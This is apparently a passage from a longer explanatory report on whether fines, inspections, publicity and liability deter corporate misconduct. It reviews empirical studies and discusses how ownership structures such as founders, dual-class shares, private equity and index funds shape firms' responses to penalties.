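*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) summarized 106 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. The measures included new laws, punishments such as fines and prosecutions, and "regulatory policy", which mostly means inspections and the budget and staff for them. Nearly half of the results concerned environmental offenses and about 30% financial ones.

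Some studies compared two groups of firms and reported the difference between them in standard deviations. Others reported the correlation between the amount of enforcement and compliance. The averages below come from studies that compared different companies at one point in time. A positive number means that more enforcement went with fewer violations.

| Measure | Form of result | Studies | Average | 95% range |
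|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws | Gap | 5 | 0.02 | −0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punishment | Gap | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy | Gap | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Four of the same researchers later did a meta-analysis of 80 results from 58 studies, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). It found that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that effect did not appear in every type of study. Combining measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

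The correlation of 0.11 for combined measures accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues also put a study in this category whenever its data mixed several measures that they couldn't separate. For example, a survey might add together managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. Such a study doesn't test a regulator that deliberately combines inspections, advice and fines. Relying on surveys is a further problem, because Rorie (2022), in *Using Meta-Analysis/Systematic Review to Examine Corporate Compliance*, reports that self-reported and official data give different results in some areas of compliance research.

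CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective", partly because punishment had no significant effect across the ten company-level studies. But the average effect in those studies was 0.08, with a range from slightly below zero to 0.18, so they are compatible with no effect and also with a bigger effect than the average for combined measures.

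Better research would not necessarily show that fines are more effective. Simpson and colleagues found that studies without statistical controls tended to show more deterrence from punishment than studies with them. Non-experimental studies also tended to show more deterrence than experiments in the two comparisons they could make. However, one common bias makes fines look less effective than they are.

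### Why fined firms look worse

Regulators mostly fine firms that break the rules. Suppose ten careless plants in a state each have ten violations a year, and 90 careful plants each have one. The regulator fines the careless plants, and each cuts its violations to five. The following year, a researcher comparing the plants finds five violations at each fined plant and one at each of the others. Fines seem to be associated with more violations, even though they prevented 50.

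Following the same plants over time solves this problem but leaves another. Suppose the careful plants hear about the fines and also halve their violations. The fines have then cut the state's total from 190 to 95. But violations have fallen by half in both groups, so a researcher who compares the fined plants with the unfined ones will conclude that the fines did nothing.

The way regulators choose their targets seems to affect results in real data. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied American paper mills in the 1980s and found that more enforcement was associated with better compliance once they had allowed for this targeting. Targeting probably also helps explain the table's odd result for regulatory policy, where eight studies show a large benefit and 18 show slightly more offending. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation might provoke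 defiance, though they call this conjecture, and a simpler explanation is that inspectors go where they expect trouble.

### Twenty-four fines at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measures how fining one plant affects neighboring plants. It uses records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had legal limits on two common water pollutants and had to report its discharges every month, so the data include violations that no inspector had found. In an average month, a little over 2% of the mills were in violation.

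Regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations in nine years. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000, averaged $48,000, and totaled about $1.2 million. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill with itself over time, and estimated separately how a fine affected the mill that paid it and how it affected every mill under the same regulator.

In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Nearly all of this drop came from a response shared by mills across the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second year, the statewide effect shrank to about 27%. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than a fine did, and its effect faded quickly.

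Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill doesn't know how tough its regulator is, so it learns from what happens to other mills. A $48,000 fine is small for a large mill, but it is evidence that the regulator is willing to impose fines, possibly larger ones next time.

Bad spells at the mills lasted no more than about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average, so the fall in violations after a fine is unlikely to be just the end of a bad spell. Shimshack and Ward also found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, which makes it less likely that mills responded to the threat of fines by hiding their discharges. They point out that employees who falsify reports risk jail, so the threat of personal punishment may help make these data believable.

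A wider crackdown is harder to rule out. A governor who wants cleaner rivers may tell officials to fine mills and also to press them in ways that leave no record, and the estimated effect of the fines would then include the effect of that pressure. The two-thirds figure is also less certain than a sample of 217 mills suggests, because it is based on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities in the data. And mills probably learn more from the first fine in years than they would from a fifth in the same year.

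### Penalties that rise with each violation

If fines work by changing what firms expect next, a regulator can start with small fines and threaten much larger ones later. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this for air pollution. In one case, workers at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The agency labeled the refinery a "high priority violator". The next year, the refinery was fined twice as much for a minor release as it had been for similar ones before. It lost the label after making two investments in pollution control.

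Fining repeat violations more heavily than first ones can deter as much as a flat fine while collecting far less money. Suppose 100 plants each have one violation, mostly through bad luck, but ten of them will have another every year unless they buy equipment that costs $30,000 a year. A flat fine must exceed $30,000 to persuade those ten to buy it, so the regulator collects over $3 million for the first violations alone. If the fine is instead $2,000 for a first violation and more than $30,000 for a repeat, the ten still buy the equipment, and the regulator collects only $200,000.

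The EPA fines repeat violators more than new ones. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimate that if it fined both alike and collected the same total, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. They estimate that keeping the damage constant with equal fines would require total fines to rise by 519%.

These figures come from a simulation, since the EPA never stopped escalating. According to a 2019 draft, which has slightly different totals, Blundell and colleagues used seven years of records on almost every plant in the most polluting industries. From the timing of plants' investments, they inferred how much plants disliked each kind of enforcement. The average plant disliked a quarter on the priority list as much as a $10,900 fine, and a new investment as much as a $480,000 fine. They then calculated how the plants would respond under other rules.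 The results depend on plants looking ahead and weighing costs much as Becker assumed.

The draft also tests the economists' ideal of a fine that matches the harm. Such fines would reduce pollution, but they would have to be much larger than current ones. Even if regulators scaled them down until pollution was the same as under the existing system, total fines would be 413% higher. That increase matters because regulators have to prove violations and defend fines in court and in politics, whereas Becker's theory treats fines as costing society almost nothing. Escalating fines more steeply than the EPA already does would make little difference.

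### Publicity as a sanction

Other firms can learn from a fine only if they hear about it. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, adopted a national rule for publicizing large penalties. If an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the agency sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications.

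*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA kept the rule internal, so employers didn't know to negotiate their penalties below the cutoff. Johnson then examined later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

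A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometers. In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimates the drop at 1.7 violations per inspection. He also finds fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, so employers seem to have made workplaces safer as well as improving compliance on paper. A smaller effect on compliance extended as far as 50 kilometers, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works.

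*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) finds that an OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. The paper's draft gives a range of 28% to 48%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release does. That figure depends heavily on the counting method, and the draft's conservative estimate was at least 40. Either number is large, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they covered in 2016.

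The 73% is also less precise than it looks. In the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*, workplaces near a facility just above the cutoff had 0.43 fewer violations than the 2.29 found near a facility just below it, a drop of 19%. The 73% is larger because crossing the cutoff only raised the chance of a press release, so Johnson scales up the difference to estimate the effect of an actual release. The 95% range for the 0.43 difference just includes zero. However, in the appendix, violations are lower in every period up to three years after the penalty, and the effect doesn't appear to fade.

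The effect seems to come mainly from workers. Employers improved only where unions were strong, even if their own staff weren't unionized. Johnson also reports larger effects in places with strong local newspapers. Customers can react too, as when Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations. This fits the evidence that firms lose most when they harm people they do business with, so publicity about pollution may deter less.

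### Larger fines or better odds of detection

Van Rooij and Fine were discussing street crime when they said that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. There is little evidence on whether this is also true for firms. *Certainty of Punishment*, a 2012 paper by the economist Lana Friesen, reports that several earlier studies of regulation had estimated the two effects separately, but none had formally compared them. In the paper's laboratory experiment, larger penalties deterred more than an equivalent increase in the chance of getting caught.

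Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations at paper mills by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7%. Imposing any fine reduced them by about two-thirds. But the estimate for fine size counts a year without fines as a fine of zero, so much of it reflects whether the regulator fined anyone. It is therefore weak evidence of what a $5 million fine would do.

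It is hard to measure how often firms get caught, because undetected violations go unrecorded. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated the detection rate for corporate fraud by studying Arthur Andersen's clients, which had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny when the firm collapsed in 2002. If these clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed existing frauds at three times the usual rate, then at most a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The economists' estimate was one-third, though the true share could be lower because even close scrutiny misses some frauds. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

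A one-in-three chance of being caught should deter many frauds if reputational losses are as large as Karpoff and colleagues found. The firm in the earlier example stood to gain $50 million and to lose $850 million if caught, so its expected loss at these odds would be about $283 million. Many firms commit fraud anyway, which suggests that their executives underestimate the odds or expect to leave before the fraud is discovered, though a typical fraud may also cost much less than the ones in those studies.

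Cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices, are another test. The economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that American authorities caught a price-fixing conspiracy with a probability of at most 13% to 17% a year. The risk adds up over time. At 15% a year, the chance of getting caught within six years is

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

They could study only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, however, so the true figure is probably lower.

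Suppose a cartel earns its members an extra $100 million a year for six years and has a 25% chance of getting caught. Fines and damages would have to exceed $2.4 billion to make it unprofitable. Actual penalties seem to be much too low by this standard. John Connor and Robert Lande estimated in 2012 that American penalties for cartels, including damages and prison, were only 9% to 21% of the level needed for optimal deterrence. Their estimate depends on disputed assumptions about how much cartels raise prices and how often they get caught.

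Raising the chance of detection may work better. In 1993, the US Justice Department expanded a program that spares the first cartel member to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller estimated that the expansion raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he inferred both figures from changes in the number of discoveries over time. Discoveries rose just after the expansion and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the program first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

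### Firms that offend again

Fines may not deter firms well, since some firms offend repeatedly. In 2021, the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. The drug maker Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009, mostly for promoting drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. One of its subsidiaries had pleaded guilty to similar conduct in 2004.

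The deterrent effect of Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine depends on how much the illegal promotion earned and how likely Pfizer was to get caught. Critics noted that the fine was less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales, but that comparison doesn't measure either factor.

Repeat offenses are also weak evidence that fines don't deter, because large firms would commit some repeat offenses simply by having more employees. Suppose each group of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance a year of committing a serious offense. A firm with 1,000 employees can expect one offense a century, while a firm with 100,000 can expect one a year, even though its staff are no less honest. To tell whether fines deter large firms, one would need to know whether they offended less often after being fined.

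That is an argument for judging large firms by their rate of offending, but not necessarily for treating them leniently. Under the EPA's system, fines depend on a plant's record, so a company that treats one fine as a cost of doing business will pay a larger one next time. A company that settles each criminal case for a similar sum has much less reason to change.

### When a fine becomes a price

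A fine can also make conduct worse. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in an experiment, published in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*, at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centers began to charge 10 shekels, a little under $3, whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

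At the six centers that introduced the fine, late arrivals roughly doubled over the next few weeks. At the other four, they stayed about the same. When the six centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later, late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. One is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and they might have feared that the center would expel their child. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour. The other is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. The second explanation fits better with what happened after the fine ended, although parents could also have concluded that the center would never impose a severe penalty.

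The experiment covered only ten day-care centers, and parents collecting children are in a very different situation from a board considering a safety upgrade. Many firms already treat fines as a cost, so a fine may not remove much guilt about violations. The experiment also doesn't show that fines fail in general, since a fine of 500 shekels would almost certainly have made parents arrive on time again.

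The paper mills also faced fines that were small for their size, yet their violations fell. This may be because the day-care fine replaced a vague worry with a fixed, low price, while a fine from a state regulator gave mills a new worry. Officials had discretion over the next fine, and the mills couldn't tell how large it would be. On this reasoning, a regulator that publishes a low, fixed schedule of fines risks repeating the day-care result, especially if some managers had been complying out of duty or fear of something worse.

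Managers' sense of duty probably matters more in some firms than in others. An engineer who maintains a valve because neglecting it would be wrong may stop maintaining it if the head office starts to compare the cost of maintenance with the fine. Simpson and colleagues found a few studies in which punishment was associated with more financial offending by individuals. But those studies compared different people at a single point in time, so they can't show that the punishment caused the offending.

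### Data-protection fines in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) looks like a good test of large fines, because since 2018 it has let regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. By January 2026, fines had totaled about €7.1 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In the largest case, Ireland's regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion in 2023, or about 1% of its revenue, for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

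Neither these totals nor Ireland's repeated fines against Meta and its subsidiaries show whether companies now protect data better, since the Meta cases concern different practices. Companies have appealed many of the largest fines, so Ireland has collected only a small fraction of the money. A firm that can delay payment for years faces a weaker threat than the size of the fine suggests.

The marketing researchers Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 popular websites used outside technology companies, many of which collect personal data. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, sites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. By the end of the year, the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising companies, the group that regulators were watching most closely. The maximum fine was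 the same throughout, so its size can't explain why compliance lasted in one category and not in the others. Sites may have expected strict enforcement at first, then relaxed where they saw no sign of it.

Firms had some reason to worry less about privacy fines. In 2025, noyb, a privacy group that brings such cases itself and wants tougher enforcement, calculated from official statistics that only about 1.3% of the cases before European data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. Many complaints are minor or mistaken, so 1.3% is not the chance that a serious violator is fined. Even so, a maximum fine that regulators rarely approach probably deters less than its size suggests.

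### Where fines have worked

Fines seem to work best when regulators can easily tell whether a firm is complying. The mills reported a number every month that anyone could compare with a legal limit. Fraud may take years to find, and by then the firm has often learned that it can get away with it.

For a fine to reduce violations, the firm must also be able to comply for less than the penalty it expects. Shimshack and Ward note that violations at the mills were seldom true accidents and depended on factors like maintenance and how attentive people were, which managers could improve fairly quickly. Gray and Shadbegian found that pulp mills, which already complied less often, also responded less to inspections. Plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections too, but more to other enforcement actions, so inspections alone may not be enough to make large firms comply.

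Small fines have worked where other firms heard about them and had reason to expect harsher penalties. This favors frequent, public fines that rise for repeat offenders over rare, enormous ones. Schell-Busey and colleagues would add regular inspections and some education or cooperation with industry, because some firms break rules they don't understand.

Most of the best evidence concerns violations that happen often and do limited harm each time. A regulator can fine a mill for a month's violations, see whether other mills improve, and raise the penalty if they don't. But a firm that takes a small risk of a disaster may have no violations on record until the disaster happens, so the regulator can't fine it beforehand unless the law also penalizes taking the risk.

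## Whether concentrated ownership and control strengthen or weaken deterrence

A fine on a firm deters only if someone there has both a reason to avoid it and the power to do so. In most large listed companies, the shareholders have the reason and the managers have the power. A founder or family with a large block of shares has both, so fines might work better on the firms they run. But a founder can keep control while owning fairly little. He then has less reason to avoid a fine, because other shareholders pay most of it and nobody can dismiss him.

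### A $5 billion fine on a founder's company

Suppose a founder owns 13% of the shares and has 60% of the votes in a company worth $500 billion. If regulators fine the company $5 billion, his shares lose $650 million in value. The other shareholders lose $4.35 billion and can't outvote him.

Few hired executives could lose $650 million on their shares. But the founder, like the chief executive with 1% in the earlier example, also profits whenever the company does. A larger stake therefore strengthens deterrence only if the firm can expect to lose money from the misconduct.

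Suppose the misconduct earns $200 million and regulators catch such conduct one time in five. The expected fine is $1 billion, so the company loses $800 million on average. The founder may still want to go ahead for reasons the other shareholders don't share, such as beating a rival or becoming famous. The table shows what the decision would cost him and what it would cost a hired chief executive who owns 0.02% of the shares and would lose $50 million in future pay if she were dismissed after regulators caught the company.

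| Who decides | Share of the $5bn fine | Average loss from going ahead | Loss as a share of their holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired chief executive (0.02% of shares) | $1m | $10.2m | 10% |
| Founder with 13% of shares | $650m | $104m | 0.16% |
| Founder with 60% of shares | $3bn | $480m | 0.16% |
| Sole owner | $5bn | $800m | 0.16% |

The founder with 13% goes ahead if the private benefit is worth more than $104 million to him. If he had to own 60% of the shares to have 60% of the votes, the benefit would have to be worth more than $480 million. The hired executive loses far less money than the founder would in either case, and nearly all of her loss comes from the threat of dismissal. But her loss is a much larger part of her wealth, so she may be the hardest to tempt.

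Large owners also have more reason to monitor managers. Someone with 0.001% of this company would save $50,000 if it avoided the fine, which wouldn't pay for much of an investigation. The founder would save $650 million, so he has good reason to look for the kind of plant manager Coffee described, who hides a violation from head office. But his monitoring doesn't prevent misconduct that he wants himself.

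Alexander and Cohen (1999), in *Why do corporations become criminals?*, found that crime was less common at public companies whose top managers owned more of the shares. They interpret corporate crime as a cost that managers impose on shareholders, and argue that managers with large stakes try harder to prevent it. This makes sense if crime usually loses the firm money, as it might if the damage to its reputation is large. If a crime is profitable for the firm, the same reasoning predicts that managers with larger stakes would be more likely to commit it.

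### Owners with most of their wealth in one firm

Founders usually have far more of their wealth in a single company than other investors do. Suppose a decision has a 60% chance of doubling a firm's value and a 40% chance of destroying nine-tenths of it. On average, the firm's value rises by 24%, so an investor with 1% of her savings in the firm would probably want it to go ahead. For a founder with everything in the firm, losing nine-tenths means that his wealth halves more than three times over. If each halving hurts him as much as a doubling pleases him, the decision is worth

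0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3.3 ≈ −0.7

doublings to him, so he refuses.

In *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011) tested whether firms take more risk when their largest shareholder is more diversified. They studied private and listed European firms, whose largest shareholder controlled 64% of the votes on average. They identified each of these shareholders' other holdings and measured how much each firm's profitability varied from year to year. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of diversification was associated with a 7.5% increase in that variation.

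Owners who like risk might choose risky firms, so Faccio and colleagues also looked at what happened after a controlling shareholder died or left. The successor usually had a less diversified portfolio, and the firm then took less risk. When a controlling shareholder bought another company and so became more diversified, the firms he already owned took more risk.

They warn against assuming that every large owner is undiversified, because some hold stakes in hundreds of firms. A bigger problem for the question of deterrence is that they measured swings in profit, which may not reflect risks to other people. A firm that puts off maintenance at a plant can report steady profits for twenty years before the plant explodes. An undiversified owner has a strong reason to prevent the explosion if it would bankrupt him, but he has no financial reason to limit damages beyond the value of the firm.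 He also has little to fear from a fine of 1% of his fortune.

### When owners become less liable

A more direct test is to see how owners behave when the amount they can lose changes. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies such a change in New England between 1867 and 1880. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe its creditors up to the face value of their shares, a rule called double liability. A banker's creditors could traditionally pursue property his wife had brought to the marriage, but new laws protected that property for couples who married after the laws passed. Bankers with similar jobs could therefore have very different amounts at risk, depending on when they had married.

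Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law reduced a banker's liability most. Age doesn't easily explain that pattern, though the men who married later may also have been younger and bolder.

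Liability can also change who the owners are. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings, and that banks in New York and Pennsylvania changed how much they borrowed when states introduced it. A law that makes owners pay more may therefore work partly by leaving shares with people prepared to watch the bank closely.

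For harm to third parties, the best evidence comes from companies that own other companies. A parent company normally has limited liability for its subsidiaries, like any shareholder. The federal Superfund law lets the EPA charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million per site. Under this law, some American courts used to make a parent pay if its subsidiary couldn't, provided the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had run the polluting facility themselves.

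Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection with plants in regions where the courts already took the narrower view. Some of the plants they compared had the same parent. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground. Their parents saved money on precautions. The plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, while output and employment barely changed.

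Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm predicts this increase, and the details also fit the model. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where the parent's liability had mattered most. It was larger when the parent was publicly traded, and it came from firms whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. Most subsidiaries can pay for a typical cleanup, and the ruling left every other pollution law in place, which may help explain why the effect was only 5% to 9%.

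If limited liability encourages parent companies to tolerate pollution, it might also encourage them to keep their dirtiest plants in subsidiaries they own only indirectly. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of these businesses did pollution-intensive work, and most of the worst polluters were many layers of ownership away from the parent. The groups may have chosen this structure to avoid liability, or they may have acquired old plants by buying the companies that owned them.

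Liability can also influence lenders. Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, finds that lenders who face more liability for pollution offer borrowers worse terms, which gives borrowers a financial reason to pollute less.

### Public companies, private companies and private equity

Listed companies usually have many small owners, and private companies a few large ones. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared the two using US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable public firms. They were also less likely to incur EPA penalties, although this result was weaker when Shive and Forster matched each private firm to a similar public one. Firms owned by private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit,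 polluted about as much as public firms.

Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, followed American coal mines as their owners moved between private and public ownership. When a mine's owner went public, production rose 11% and safety violations rose 33%. The increases began that year and were concentrated in firms whose ownership became most dispersed and in firms that relied more on bonuses.

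Chen and Wittry argue that small shareholders don't find it worthwhile to watch managers closely, so they pay managers for output instead. A mine often has to stop digging for safety work, so a manager with a production bonus is tempted to skip that work. The listed company Massey Energy owned the Upper Big Branch mine, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. In the two years before the explosion, output per hour at the mine rose sharply. Inspectors recorded nearly 1,700 violations in those years, but the fines came to a little over $3 million, or roughly $2,000 per violation.

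A company that goes public changes in many ways, so Chen and Wittry also used a second test. In the mid-2010s, California and Norway ordered two large public funds to sell their shares in companies that mined coal for power stations. Both funds were known for monitoring managers. Violations and production per mine then rose at these companies, but not at companies that mined coal for steelmaking, which the orders didn't cover. The affected companies also raised the profit targets that managers had to reach to earn a bonus. Investors who sell their shares in a polluting industry may therefore make it more dangerous.

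The increase in violations was smaller at mines with unions or stricter safety enforcement, so outside pressure can partly replace an attentive owner. But owners can use pay to undo that pressure. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that executives' contracts often weaken penalties on both the firm and its managers. If a law adds $100,000 to a manager's expected penalty and the misconduct earns the firm millions, the owners can pay him $100,000 more. The paper also warns that reducing fines for firms that report themselves can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable, which is a problem for Arlen and Kraakman's proposal.

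Private equity funds are a useful test because they control their firms closely and have strong incentives to make money. In *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, Bellon (2022) studied 166,279 American oil and gas wells that used fracking, which means pumping water and chemicals into rock to release the fuel. In states with stricter environmental enforcement, private equity ownership reduced the relative use of toxic chemicals by about 25%.

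The effect reversed where legal risk was low. In 2016, a federal judge blocked a planned rule on fracking on federal and Native American land, and for about two years there was little prospect of a new one. On that land, firms backed by private equity increased their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% relative to their wells elsewhere. Bellon also studied deals in which a fund paid for wells in return for a share of the income but had no control over the company. Those wells were no cleaner in the strict states, so the improvement seems to have come from control rather than money.

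An owner with tight control makes a firm respond more strongly to legal penalties for harm, or to their absence. This helps explain why private equity has reduced food poisoning at restaurants and injuries at work, yet worsened care in nursing homes. A diner who gets food poisoning can often sue, while a neglected patient may be unable to prove what happened, or even to complain.

Greenhouse gases are close to that last case, because most firms pay little for emitting them. In *Controlled Firms*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025) studied 3,769 firms in 35 countries and found that those whose controlling owners cared little about the environment emitted about 25% more carbon than widely held firms. They conclude that owners' preferences affect emissions, but not enough to solve the problem.

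Theory suggests a reason why large owners might be worse than small ones when the law is weak. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, start from the fact that a large shareholder pays more for a precaution than a small one but breathes the same air. If a precaution costs the firm C and prevents harm H that is spread evenly over N people, a shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm gains from it only if

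H / N > s × C

In the earlier example, the plant's $30 million precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm. If a million people share that harm equally, the precaution is worth $100 to each of them. A shareholder among them who owns a millionth of the firm pays $30 for it and favors it. The founder, who owns 13%, pays $3.9 million to spare himself $100 of expected harm, so he opposes it.

This seems to contradict Shive and Forster's finding that private firms pollute less. However, the private energy firms in their data were most often cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. A cooperative has many owners, each with a small stake, and many of them live near its power plants, so their interests are much closer to those of the small shareholders in Kwok and colleagues' paper than to a founder's. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains, because Shive and Forster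 couldn't separate the types of private firm.

Kwok and colleagues' theory fits the coal mines less well, because it assumes that shareholders vote on pollution and that firms follow the vote. The mines' small shareholders may well have wanted fewer accidents, but they had no vote on safety, and managers with production bonuses made the decision.

### More votes than shares

A dual-class share structure, or a similar arrangement, can give a founder 60% of the votes with only 13% of the shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does “Wedge” Size in Dual-Class Firms Matter?* (2023) calls the gap between the two percentages the "wedge." Supporters say the structure protects innovative founders from investors who want quick profits, while critics say it leaves a company with a leader who has too little at stake and whom nobody can remove. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019) reports that young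 American firms increasingly use the structure.

Most of the research is about whether the wedge harms the other shareholders, and it generally does. *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* cites work by Gompers and colleagues which found that a firm is worth more when insiders own more of the shares and less when they have more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that as the wedge widens, chief executives are paid more and their firms make more acquisitions that reduce the share price. Private benefits like these tempt the founder in the table. Someone who will spend other shareholders' money on a bad acquisition will probably also take risks that could cost those shareholders a fine.

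A wedge between voting power and ownership can also make a founder less cautious. In *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied companies that adopted unequal voting rights, which let their dominant shareholders sell much of their stock and diversify their wealth while keeping control. When insiders sold a lot, the companies invested more. Bauguess and colleagues see this as a benefit because it brought insiders' interests closer to those of other shareholders, who were already diversified. The benefit is less clear for people who live near a company's plant, because less of the owner's wealth is at risk if something goes wrong.

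Evidence on harm to outsiders is more limited. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that firms with a larger wedge scored worse on social responsibility, mainly in how they treated employees and local communities. These scores depend heavily on companies' own disclosures, so they measure harm only roughly.

Two other studies are more favorable to concentrated control. *Excess control rights in family firms*, which examined 2,516 listed Chinese companies, reports that excess voting rights may deter financial misconduct when a family is in charge, because the family cares about its reputation as well as its money. *Managerial Response to Investor Environmental Demand* (Gillan, Sekerci and Starks, 2023) found that managers of family and dual-class firms responded more strongly than other managers to signs that investors wanted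 a cleaner company.

A controller who can overrule everyone else can make a firm safer or more dangerous with equal ease. A family whose name has been on the product for three generations may use that power to make the firm safer. Fines and damages have less influence on a founder who bears 13% of the cost and doesn't care what people think of him.

### Investors who own the whole market

Unlike owners with concentrated stakes, large index funds hold a small stake in nearly every listed company and control none of them, so they own shares in many of the companies harmed as well as in the one that does the harm.

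Suppose a fund manager's clients own 7% of every listed company. An oil company can gain $1 billion by taking a risk that costs other listed companies a combined $3 billion on average. The founder, who owns 13% of the oil company, gains $130 million. The fund's clients gain $70 million on their oil shares but lose $210 million on the others. They are $140 million worse off, so they should want the company not to take the risk, even if it would never be fined.

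The law professor Madison Condon argued in 2020 that a fund with shares in the whole economy should be willing to lose money on its oil companies if lower emissions protected the rest of its portfolio. Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, argued that such funds should concentrate on risks that diversification can't remove, such as climate change and financial crises. A fund can offset one company's losses with another's gains, but a banking crisis hurts nearly all of its companies at once.

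The argument depends on the victims being listed companies. If the $3 billion of harm falls on the oil company's neighbors instead, the fund's clients are $70 million better off. Roberto Tallarita has raised this objection about climate change, because much of the damage will fall on people in poor countries and on others whose losses barely affect an American fund.

Fund managers also gain little from saving their clients money. A manager that charges 0.1% a year would earn an extra $140,000 in annual fees by saving its clients $140 million, and every rival fund that holds the same shares would benefit too. The manager also owes a duty to the clients of each separate fund, and those in an energy fund would lose money.

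These investors' record is mixed. In 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, helped a small hedge fund put three new directors on ExxonMobil's board. But the hedge fund had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for Exxon's own shareholders, so this isn't clear evidence that the three managers were protecting the rest of their portfolios. Shive and Forster found that public companies with more mutual fund ownership emitted less, although the funds may simply have preferred cleaner companies. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals from shareholders in the year to mid-2021 and about 4% three years later. It said many of the later proposals were too prescriptive, but it was also under heavy political pressure. In 2024, Texas and other states sued all three managers, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce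 output and raise prices.

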